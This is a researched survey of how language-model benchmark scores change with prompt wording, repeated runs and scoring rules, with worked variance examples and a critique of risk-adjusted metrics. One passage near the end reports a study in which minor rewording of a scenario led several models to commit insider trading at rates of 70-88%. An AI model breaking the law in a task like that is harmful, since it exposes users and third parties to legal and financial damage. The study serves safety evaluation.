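# Evaluating AI robustness across prompts: variance, spread and risk-sensitive performance metrics

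## What is measured when an AI system is tested on many prompts?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to other text, called a prompt. Researchers, companies and governments compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. The usual result is the percentage of tasks each model got right. This percentage depends partly on how the tasks are worded, because a model may answer one phrasing of a question correctly and another wrongly. It can also vary between runs, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. An evaluation that accounts for this variation produces a set of scores for each model, called a score distribution, and anyone comparing two models has to summarise their distributions first.

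Most benchmarks have avoided the problem by fixing the wording. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that each task in MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, three widely used benchmarks, had a single instruction template, which is a fixed text with a slot for the question. The paper also noted that many developers publish scores without disclosing the template.

### The score table

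Suppose an evaluator takes five tasks, writes two wordings of each, and runs every wording twice. The evaluator records 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which gives a table of 20 results.

| Task | Wording 1, run 1 | Wording 1, run 2 | Wording 2, run 1 | Wording 2, run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
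| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The accuracy is 50%. A system that always solved half of a benchmark and never solved the other half would also score 50%, and so would one that had a 50% chance of passing each task. A user would find these systems very different. Tasks B, C and D all average 0.5, but rephrasing the prompt helps on B and C, while only retrying helps on D, and neither helps on E. Averaging by wording also hides these differences, since each wording scores 50%.

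### Tasks, wordings and runs

Three things vary in the table, and the first is task difficulty. A different sample of tasks would have given a different average. Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Variation between tasks makes generalized accuracy uncertain, but not benchmark accuracy.

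Runs differ because most language models choose each next word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. The effect on a benchmark average is often small. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes three runs per benchmark with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of results varied by less than one point, though on one benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) reached 4.2 points. A stable average can hide changes in individual results. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, was run five times on ten model deployments. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1 because gains and losses mostly cancelled out, but 49 of the 280 deployment-task pairs switched between pass and fail at least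 once.

"Robustness across prompts" usually refers to how much performance varies between wordings of one task. The phrase can be ambiguous, because two different tasks are also two different prompts, so "the worst 5% of prompts" may mean the hardest tasks or the wordings that happen to give the worst results. It helps to decide separately what varies and how to summarise the variation. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates the two for systems that learn by trial and error. It lists the axes along which performance varies (over training time, across training runs, and across repeated trials of a finished system) and measures both dispersion (the width of the distribution) and risk (how heavy and long its lower tail is) for each.

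Variation across wordings can be measured at two levels. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) uses "global variance" for changes in the average score from one template to the next, and "local variance" for changes in the score on a single example. The gap between the best and worst wording's average can never exceed the gap for a single task, averaged over tasks, and it is usually smaller because one wording is rarely the best for every task. In the table above, the global gap is 0 because every wording has the same average, but the local gap is 0.4 because B and C flip completely. A company that must fix one template for all its customers might reasonably look at the global figure, while a customer with one question has more reason to care about the local one.

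### When two wordings are the same request

Comparing results across prompt variants is of little use unless the variants ask for the same thing. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use a behavioural test, under which a change preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. They altered questions from six benchmarks by adding typos and by dropping, merging and splitting words. Another model checked 2,400 of the altered questions and flagged five as failing the test. In those five, the changes had damaged words that were essential to the logic, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" or a "to" that specified how two quantities were related.

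Automatic rewriting of whole instructions is riskier. When Mizrahi and colleagues had a model paraphrase instructions and then read the results, they judged about 90% correct for one benchmark and 84% for another. Scores on the remainder would have measured a changed task. (They removed these before testing.)

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets a stricter standard, under which variants must keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Asking a model to reason step by step would meet Romanou and colleagues' standard, because the correct answer stays the same. Messing treats it as a separate design factor because it may change which ability the test measures. The stricter standard seems better for attributing a change in score to wording alone.

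An adversary searches for prompts that make the system fail and keeps the ones that work. The failure rate on these adversarial prompts therefore reflects the adversary's effort as well as the system's weakness, and it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter such a failure. Prompts with random typos fall somewhere between adversarial and ordinary prompts. Nobody chooses the typos to cause failures, but a careful writer wouldn't send many of them.

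### The basic statistics

An evaluator might test a system, X, with five wordings of the same set of pass/fail tasks and get pass rates of 0.35, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.95.

| Statistic | Meaning | Value for X |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The sum of the scores divided by their number | 0.70 |
| Variance | The average squared distance of the scores from the mean | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | The square root of the variance, in the same units as the scores | 0.20 |
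| Spread | The best score minus the worst | 0.60 |
| Quantile | The score below which a given share of outcomes falls | 50% quantile (the median): 0.75 |
| Skew | The asymmetry of the distribution | Left-skewed |

The scores differ from the mean by −0.35, −0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. The squares of these differences add up to 0.20, and dividing by 5 gives a variance of 0.04. With so few scores, quantiles need a convention. A common one takes the lowest score that has at least the stated share of outcomes at or below it, which makes the 20% quantile of X 0.35.

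X is left-skewed because its one very low score lies further from the mean than any high score does. That score also pulls the mean below the median. Subtracting every score from 1 gives 0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.65, a right-skewed set with a mean of 0.30 but the same variance, standard deviation and spread as X. These three measures show how widely the scores vary, but not whether the outlying score is very low or very high.

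### Variance between prompts and within them

Each of X's five scores is itself an average over many passes and fails. Pooling all those single results gives a larger variance, which splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the prompt averages + average variance within a prompt

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. For X, the variance between prompts is the 0.04 already computed. Within a prompt whose pass rate is p, the variance of single results is p(1−p), as explained below. This averages 0.17 over the five wordings, so the total variance is 0.21. Roughly a fifth of the variation in single results therefore comes from differences between the wordings' pass rates. The rest comes from tasks, including any that react to wording in opposite directions, and from chance.

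The same law, applied twice, separates all three sources, as Romanou and colleagues show. Start with the variance of the task averages. Add the variance between wordings of the same task, after averaging over runs. Then add the variance between runs of the same wording. In the table of five tasks:

- The task averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a variance of 0.10.
- B and C each have a variance of 0.25 between wordings and the other tasks have none, for an average of 0.10.
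- D has a variance of 0.25 between runs and the other tasks have none, for an average of 0.05.

The sum is 0.25, the variance of the 20 results. Messing's model further divides the wording part into an effect that a wording has on all tasks alike and an interaction, where a wording improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others. In this example, the wording part is all interaction.

Which sources of variance can be separated depends on the test design. With one run per wording, a chance flip on task D would look the same as sensitivity to phrasing. Romanou and colleagues used a single run, so they describe their wording component as an upper bound. Repeating runs without rewording separates differences between tasks from chance but doesn't measure the effect of phrasing. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports such figures for a coding benchmark, where the intraclass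 correlation (the share of variance that lies between tasks) ranged from 0.59 to 0.95.

Results also depend on which prompt variants are tested. On MMLU, Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average to prompt terms, with accuracy ranging from 83.9% to 85.3% across four variants. Romanou and colleagues, also on MMLU, attribute more than half of the variance in single results to their perturbations. The two percentages are shares of different totals and come from very different rewordings, so they don't contradict each other, and neither is a property of MMLU alone.

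### The limit that bounded scores impose

Scores between 0 and 1 leave only so much room for variance. Let Y be a score and m its mean. The variance of any quantity equals the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

Var(Y) = E[Y²] − m²

If Y is either 0 or 1, then Y² = Y, so E[Y²] = m and

Var(Y) = m − m² = m(1−m)

The pooled variance of pass/fail results depends only on the mean, so it provides no additional information. Any system with 50% accuracy has a pooled variance of 0.25, whether its failures come from hard tasks, bad phrasings or bad luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes the error bars in a report on Meta's Llama 3 models for the same reason. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, so for pass/fail results it is "a simple function of the accuracy".

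At a given accuracy, the total variation can be split differently between variation across questions and variation across repeated answers to the same question. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, and found that most of the variation was between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and between repeated answers at 0.8. The total was about the same at both temperatures.

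When a score Y can take any value from 0 to 1, its mean m only sets an upper limit on its variance. Y² is at most Y, so E[Y²] is at most m, and the variance is at most m(1−m). The variance equals this limit only when every score is 0 or 1. The wording averages of X have a variance of 0.04, well below their limit of 0.21, and this variance gives information that the mean does not.

| Mean score | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation |
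|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.14 |

The limit on variance shrinks towards zero at both ends of the scale. A model that improves from 0.90 to 0.98 may show less variance only because its scores have less room to vary. A model that scores near zero can look steady for the same reason. Sadrieh addresses this problem at the level of individual questions. A question that a model gets wrong under every template contributes zero variance and makes the model look more stable than it is. He therefore averages only over questions the model answers correctly under at least one template. In the five-task table, this excludes task E and raises the average variance between wordings from 0.10 to 0.125.

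### Two systems whose distributions cross

A second system, Y, is tested on the same tasks with the same five wordings. Each row lists a system's scores from worst to best, so the two scores in a column may come from different wordings.

| System | Worst | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Best | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

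The distributions cross, with Y ahead at the lowest of the five positions and X ahead at the other four, so the choice between them depends on the metric. If X were ahead at all five, anyone who prefers higher scores could choose it without deciding on a metric. X has the higher mean, median and best score. Y has the higher worst score, and its smaller spread and standard deviation also count in its favour for anyone who values a narrow distribution. More testing would make these numbers more precise but would not remove the disagreement between the metrics.

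Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar conflict with real models. On LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language tasks, models built on LLaMA performed about as well as models built on T5 when each had its best instruction, but worse on average because they did badly on many paraphrases. A developer who can test many instructions and ship the best one might consider the two groups equal, but one whose users write their own prompts would consider the LLaMA-based models worse.

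## How much do scores change when only the wording changes?

Rewording a prompt can change a model's score by less than a point or by most of the scale's range. The size of the change depends on the kind of rewording, the model, the task and how the evaluator reads the answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the change comes from the models themselves.

### Formatting, typos and paraphrases

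The best-known figure comes from Sclar and colleagues (2023), who changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and separators. Sadrieh reports that accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between two equivalent formats. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much scores usually change.

Mizrahi and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, collecting about 5,000 paraphrased instructions for 39 tasks and 6.5 million results from 20 models. Even a one-word edit could help one model and hurt another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

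These models are now several years old. Romanou and colleagues tested newer and larger ones on four kinds of change: word-level changes, such as typos and split or missing words; padding around the prompt, such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks; added context, such as personas and emotional phrases; and paraphrase. For each kind, they measured how far accuracy fell from the original text to the worst-scoring variant, then averaged the drop over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows these average drops, in percentage points, for five of their eight models.

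| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level errors lowered scores by 6 to 10 points for every model, including the strongest. Padding mostly hurt the open models. Paraphrases did almost no harm except to GPT-5. It ran with little internal reasoning and might have done better with more. Each figure reflects the worst of several variants, and a larger group of variants is more likely to include a bad one, so comparisons between columns are only rough.

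The small drop in scores from paraphrasing may also be misleading. GPT-4o, another language model, wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. People don't usually standardise the language when they rephrase a question.

Accuracy also fell fairly steadily as the researchers added more typos to each prompt. When they applied two kinds of change in succession to MMLU prompts, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate overall but hardly more robust. Its average loss from three word-level changes shrank from 2.79 points to 2.38.

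### Model size and choice of task

If larger models were reliably steadier, a developer could skip the test. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, looked for this pattern in ten small open models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). They ran each model on 500 examples from each of five benchmarks and computed the spread over four wordings. The last column of the table is the rank correlation between size and spread, which is 1 if the larger model always has the larger spread and −1 if it always has the smaller.

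| Benchmark | Smallest spread | Median spread | Largest spread | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.028 | 0.283 | 0.916 | 0.26 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.008 | 0.189 | 0.538 | 0.47 |
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 0.236 | 0.460 | 0.754 | −0.24 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.046 | 0.098 | 0.568 | 0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.260 | 0.30 |

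None of the correlations differs clearly from zero, but a study of only ten models could easily miss a moderate relationship. Romanou and colleagues' results are also mixed. Padding lowered Llama 3.1's scores about half as much at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion, but it lowered scores more for the 8-billion Qwen model than for the 4-billion one.

The choice of task mattered more. Qwen-2.5-3B had the smallest spread of all ten models on SST-2, at 0.028, and the second largest on AG News, at 0.610. Mistral-7B had a spread of 0.500 on SST-2 but only 0.014 on MMLU-Pro. A single robustness figure for either model would be close to meaningless. Mistral-7B's spread on MMLU-Pro was small partly because it answered only about 28% of the questions correctly. Guessing among ten options gets 10%, so a bad prompt couldn't lower its score by much.

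The spread of 0.916 is suspicious. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the model must have scored 0.084 or less with its worst wording, even though guessing between the two possible answers would score about 0.5. The model is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The evaluation cut off its output after 32 tokens (short pieces of text), so it may often have run out of space before it reached an answer. The same model had the largest spread on all five benchmarks. Without it, the SST-2 spreads run from 0.028 to 0.500, which is still a wide range.

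### The coefficient of variation

Systems can be scored on measures other than accuracy, and a standard deviation of 0.02 can be large on one scale and small on another. The coefficient of variation accounts for this by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. It is 29% for System X from the previous section, which has a standard deviation of 0.20 and a mean of 0.70, and 11% for System Y.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, used this measure on embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that computers can compare their meanings, for example in a search engine. Many embedding models take a short instruction that describes the task. They tested six models on 11 datasets with about 40 instructions each. Each model's median coefficient of variation was between 2% and 6%. For a task with an average score of 0.60, that is a standard deviation of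 roughly 0.01 to 0.04. But the medians don't show the much larger variation on some tasks, where the coefficient reached 30% to 45% for the BGE models, a family of English embedding models.

The coefficient of variation depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. If we record X's error rates instead of its pass rates, the standard deviation is still 0.20 but the mean is now 0.30, so the coefficient rises from 29% to 67% even though the system hasn't changed. Dividing by the mean also makes a weak system look less stable than a strong one with the same standard deviation, so a comparison of coefficients is partly a comparison of average scores.

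### Changes in ranking

If a rewording lowered every model's score by the same amount, it would do little harm to a leaderboard. Mizrahi and colleagues tested this with Kendall's W, which measures how far different judges agree on a ranking. Here the judges are the paraphrases and each one ranks the models. With m paraphrases and n models,

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

where Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i received and R̄ is the average of these sums. Suppose two paraphrases rank three models. If they agree completely, the rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, the squared differences from the average add up to 8, and W = 96/96 = 1. If they give opposite rankings, every model has a rank sum of 4 and W = 0.

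| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Lowest W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

Model rankings agreed only weakly across paraphrases on every LMENTRY task. On 15 of the 25 tasks in LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, at least one pair of valid paraphrases produced rankings that disagreed more than they agreed. One model, T0pp, ranked first under one instruction for a BIG-bench Hard task and ninth under another. The problem isn't confined to odd machine-written instructions, since it also appeared on BIG-bench Lite, where people wrote the paraphrases.

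Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but this includes swaps between nearly tied models. Their rank correlations are more informative. When the prompt had no worked examples, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original after padding with quotation marks or line breaks, and 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. Splitting words can lower a model's accuracy without changing its rank, because it lowers the other models' accuracy too.

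On the leaderboard that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen studied, developers can submit a model with its own instructions, so they can improve its rank by choosing favorable wording. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen calculated that bge-large would rise from fifth place to third out of six if it used its best instruction on each task while its competitors kept their defaults. Someone who chose the instructions for all six models could put any of them first, including the one that normally came last. Most of the models' published scores were above the median for the instructions tested. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this needn't be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from whichever prompt worked best during development.

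### Effects on whole templates and on single questions

A bad template might make every question a little harder, or it might spoil some questions and rescue others. Sadrieh measured the balance between these with the two gaps from the previous section: the global spread, between template averages, and the local spread, on single questions. He combines them into an "interaction fraction":

interaction fraction = 1 − global spread / local spread

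If one template is best on every question and another is worst on every question, the two spreads are equal and the fraction is 0. In the previous section's table of five tasks, the global spread was 0 and the local spread was 0.4, so the fraction was 1.

Sadrieh gave four models further training (fine-tuning) and tested them on 11 datasets with 5 to 15 human-written templates each. The interaction fraction averaged 54%. It was lower for the larger model in each family: 53% versus 57% for Llama, and 41% versus 66% for Qwen. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it was only 7% to 21%, because a few templates worked badly for nearly every question. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it ranged from 51% to 93%.

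The 54% is a ratio of two spreads, so it can't be compared with the variance shares in the previous section. It also depends on how many templates the evaluator tries, because one odd result is enough to give a question a large local spread. But the number of templates can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset CB had 15 templates, three times as many as HellaSwag, and its fraction was between 15% and 52%.

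A developer can fix a problem like HellaSwag's by choosing a better template. A better template does little for WiC, where almost any choice will be the wrong one for some questions.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring?

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. If some wordings produce such answers more often than others, the score will vary even though the model's knowledge stays the same.

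Karmakar and Chatterjee give a very clear example. They asked five models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge and scored the first character of each response, as they had for the other prompts. Average accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.14. The models were starting with words like "The" or "Let", and the program was looking for a letter from A to D. A scoring rule that searched the same responses for a stated final answer brought accuracy back to 0.76. Asking each model to add one final letter to its reasoning brought it to 0.81. Nearly all of the apparent collapse came from the scoring. (Karmakar and Chatterjee left this prompt out when they calculated the spreads given above.)

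Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the same thing explains many of the score changes reported in the literature. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and scored the results in two ways. First, they used the traditional method for multiple-choice questions, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Then they let the model write its answer freely and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether it matched the correct one.

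On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Rankings of the four open models also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the traditional program could already recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, both methods gave a correlation of about 0.96.

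(Hua and colleagues also report that Gemma-2's accuracy varied by 0.17 between templates under the judge. This must be a mistake. Twelve scores with a range of 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.17/√24, or about 0.035, which is seven times the reported figure. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

I'll take the standard deviations at face value, since a second judge reproduced nearly all of them.

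Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge made a noticeable difference for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Other results in the paper support its conclusion less well. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge raised the correlation among the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. The correlation for all seven models is higher, at 0.90, probably because the three added models are clearly stronger and so easy to rank. Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of these questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond.

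When the judge scored Gemma-2's answers on ARC-Challenge, the average barely changed across prompt wordings, yet 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong. In Sadrieh's terms, Hua and colleagues showed that much of the global variation came from scoring, but their human check shows that local variation remains.

Sadrieh avoids comparing option probabilities as his main method because he thinks it can hide sensitivity to wording. The correct option may stay slightly more probable than the others even when the text the model would write changes a great deal. Hua and colleagues, however, found that the same kind of method exaggerated sensitivity. Both could be right, for different models and templates.

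Scoring errors are a less convincing explanation for the effect of typos, because scores fell further as the number of typos grew, even though the requested answer format stayed the same. An unreadable answer can also be a real failure, even if it's correct, such as when a company's software has to extract a letter from the response.

### Does sensitivity disappear when a model masters a task?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) propose instead that models are sensitive to wording on tasks that are hard for them. They measure output consistency, the share of questions for which a model gives equivalent answers every time. They ran nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that combined paraphrases, different numbers of worked examples, random noise and two temperatures. The experiment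 therefore doesn't test wording alone.

Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers to 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that improving models will mostly make them robust without separate work, and that researchers may not need to spend as much effort measuring robustness.

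Some of this relationship between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic. If a model's answers to a question differ, at least one of them must be wrong, so the model's error rate limits how often it can be inconsistent. With 24 configurations and 97% accuracy, at most 24 × 0.03 = 72% of questions can have inconsistent answers, so consistency can't fall below 28%. The observed values are far above this minimum.

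Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use a stronger comparison. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would answer a question correctly in all 24 configurations with probability 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. Real models did so much more often. This shows that errors aren't spread randomly across answers, which is unsurprising because some reviews are harder than others. The comparison doesn't settle whether consistency rises with ability or only because scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

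Scores below 50% are a better test because the two explanations predict opposite trends there. As accuracy rises from 0% towards 50%, the largest possible variance grows, so this limit alone would make better models look less robust. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce results for 14 models on FinQA, a set of financial questions. Robustness here is 1 minus the average gap between a question's best and worst scores.

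| Model | Score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The least capable model has the highest robustness of all 14 because it is almost always wrong. Robustness falls up to a score of about 0.3, as the limit on how much scores can vary predicts. It then rises even though the room for variation is still growing, which the limit can't explain. So there seems to be a real link between ability and robustness, at least on this dataset, in addition to an effect of the scale.

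Romanou and colleagues' variance shares support the same conclusion. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models' results and somewhat more than a quarter in the commercial models' results. Each share is a fraction of the model's own total variance, so a smaller total doesn't automatically lower it.

But a model's accuracy does not predict its consistency well enough to replace testing. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model's consistency was 78% and the smaller model's was 56%. Sadrieh's training method, which combines what a model learns from different templates, nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same question in the two smaller models, with little loss of accuracy. In the same experiments, other training methods raised accuracy without reliably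 reducing this variance. Accuracy is a reasonable guide to which tasks a model will handle consistently, but a poor guide to which of two similarly accurate models will be more consistent.

### Wording and law-breaking

All the results so far concern ability. Safety evaluations often measure which action a model takes, and there may be no equivalent of mastering the task. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, gave models an opportunity for insider trading in a scenario and counted how often they broke the law, so lower scores are better. Paraphrasing sentences or changing the formatting raised three models' violation rates from zero to between 70% and 88%. Llama-3.3, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen were all severely inconsistent, and changes in wording and grammar had the largest effect.

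An evaluator who happened to use the safest wording would have reported that these three models never broke the law. That is a much more serious error than misjudging a model's exam score by a few points. But this is only one scenario, and we can't tell from the extremes how many wordings led to violations. A model that breaks the law under one wording in fifty could have the same spread as one that breaks it under half of them.

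### The shape of the distributions

The studies disagree on the typical shape of the score distribution, including the direction of its skew. The LLaMA-based models in Mizrahi and colleagues' study did well with their best instructions but badly with many others, which suggests a right-skewed distribution.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen plotted full score distributions and found tails on both sides. The default instructions for the BGE models scored in the lower tail on three tasks, and in a few cases the published score was far below the main group of scores. On a retrieval task, the scores for Qwen3's embedding model had a second, smaller peak above the main one, and the published score was in that upper peak. A mean and standard deviation would not describe either case well.

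Gemma-2's scores on ARC-Challenge probably formed two groups as well. Scores between 0.25 and 0.90 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.325, which occurs when half of them are at each end. The actual standard deviation was close to that, at 0.28, so most templates must have done either very well or very badly. The judge's results show that this split came mainly from the scoring method.

Word-level errors lowered scores and hardly ever raised them. In six of the eight models Romanou and colleagues tested, the drop from the original text to the worst variant equaled the full range of scores, which means no variant scored higher than the original. A benchmark with error-free questions therefore measures performance near the top of the range that users who make typos will get.

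The amount of variation also differs between questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation for each question separately. On the easier datasets, most questions showed no variation and a few showed a lot. On the harder datasets, the variation was more evenly spread. An average over all questions can make a model look slightly unreliable everywhere when it is very unreliable on only a few.

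Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025. Most of the other models in these studies are older or much smaller, and the largest spreads come from them. The losses of 6.5 and 9.3 points that Romanou and colleagues found from word-level errors are probably the best available guide to more recent frontier models, though GPT-5's loss might have been smaller if it had been allowed to reason longer.

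## When does variance or standard deviation rank systems wrongly?

An average can hide bad results, so evaluators often report a measure of variability beside it or subtract that measure from the average. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, call the mean paired with the standard deviation "ubiquitous" in machine learning. The idea comes from finance, where investors have compared investments by the mean and variance of their returns since Harry Markowitz proposed the method in the 1950s. It works well when outcomes vary little, but when they vary a lot and the distribution is skewed, it can rank a system below another that is no better on any prompt.

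Three invented systems, scored from 0 to 100, are enough to show the problems.

| System | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 on 90% of prompts, 100 on the other 10% | 55 | 15 |
| B | 57 on 96% of prompts, 7 on the other 4% | 55 | 9.8 |
| C | 50 on every prompt | 50 | 0 |

A is right-skewed and B is left-skewed.

### Penalties for good results

A cautious evaluator might give each system the value

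value = mean − k × standard deviation

where a larger k means a heavier penalty for variability. C's value is always 50. A's value is 55 − 15k, which falls below 50 once k exceeds 1/3. At k = 1, A gets 40 and C gets 50. Yet A scores at least 50 on every prompt, so nobody who prefers higher scores has a reason to choose C. All of A's variability comes from the prompts on which it beats C.

The same thing can happen with any improvement that reaches only some prompts. Start with a system that always scores the same, and add a gain of g points on a share p of prompts. The mean rises by pg. The standard deviation rises from 0 to g√(p(1−p)). The improvement therefore lowers the system's value when

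k × g√(p(1−p)) > pg

Dividing both sides by g√(p(1−p)) gives

k > √(p/(1−p))

For A, p is 0.1 and the right-hand side is √(1/9), or 1/3. The size of the gain cancels out, so the result depends only on the share of prompts with a gain, whether the improved answers are slightly better or perfect.

| k | Share of prompts an improvement must exceed to raise the value |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% |
| 1/2 | 20% |
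| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |

An evaluator who subtracts two standard deviations from the mean score as a precaution would rate a system lower after it improved to perfect answers on half of the prompts, even if its answers to the other half did not change.

On pass/fail tests, subtracting k standard deviations from the mean can rank a system that passes some tasks below one that passes none. At k = 1, a system that fails every task has a value of 0, while one that passes 10% of tasks has a value of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The value stays below 0 until the pass rate reaches 50%. In *Why Risk Is Not Variance*, Cox (2008) proves more generally that choosing by mean and variance violates the principle that a rational person should prefer a higher probability of a fixed gain to a lower one. He gives this as a reason why analysts of health, safety and engineering risks work with probabilities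 and consequences instead of variances.

Most real systems have scores that vary across prompts. If the score on one of n prompts rises from x by a small amount d, the mean m rises by d/n and the standard deviation σ changes by d(x − m)/(nσ). The value m − kσ therefore falls when x is greater than m + σ/k. At k = 1, a small improvement on any prompt that scores more than one standard deviation above the mean lowers the value. For System X from the first section, raising the score on the best wording from 0.95 to 1.00 lifts the mean from 0.70 to 0.71 and the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.213, so the value drops slightly, from 0.500 to 0.497, when it should have risen.

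Subtracting a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation doesn't help. If the multiple is λ, an improvement to a steady system lowers its value when λ exceeds 1/(g(1−p)), so larger gains are more likely to lower the value. The result also depends on the units, since a λ of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 100 is equivalent to a λ of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who copies λ between benchmarks with these different scales will apply a very different penalty.

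The coefficient of variation has the same fault. It is 27% for A and 0% for C, so choosing the system with the lower value means choosing the worse one. For this reason, *On the Coefficient of Variation as a Measure of Risk Sensitivity* rejects it as a standard for rational choice.

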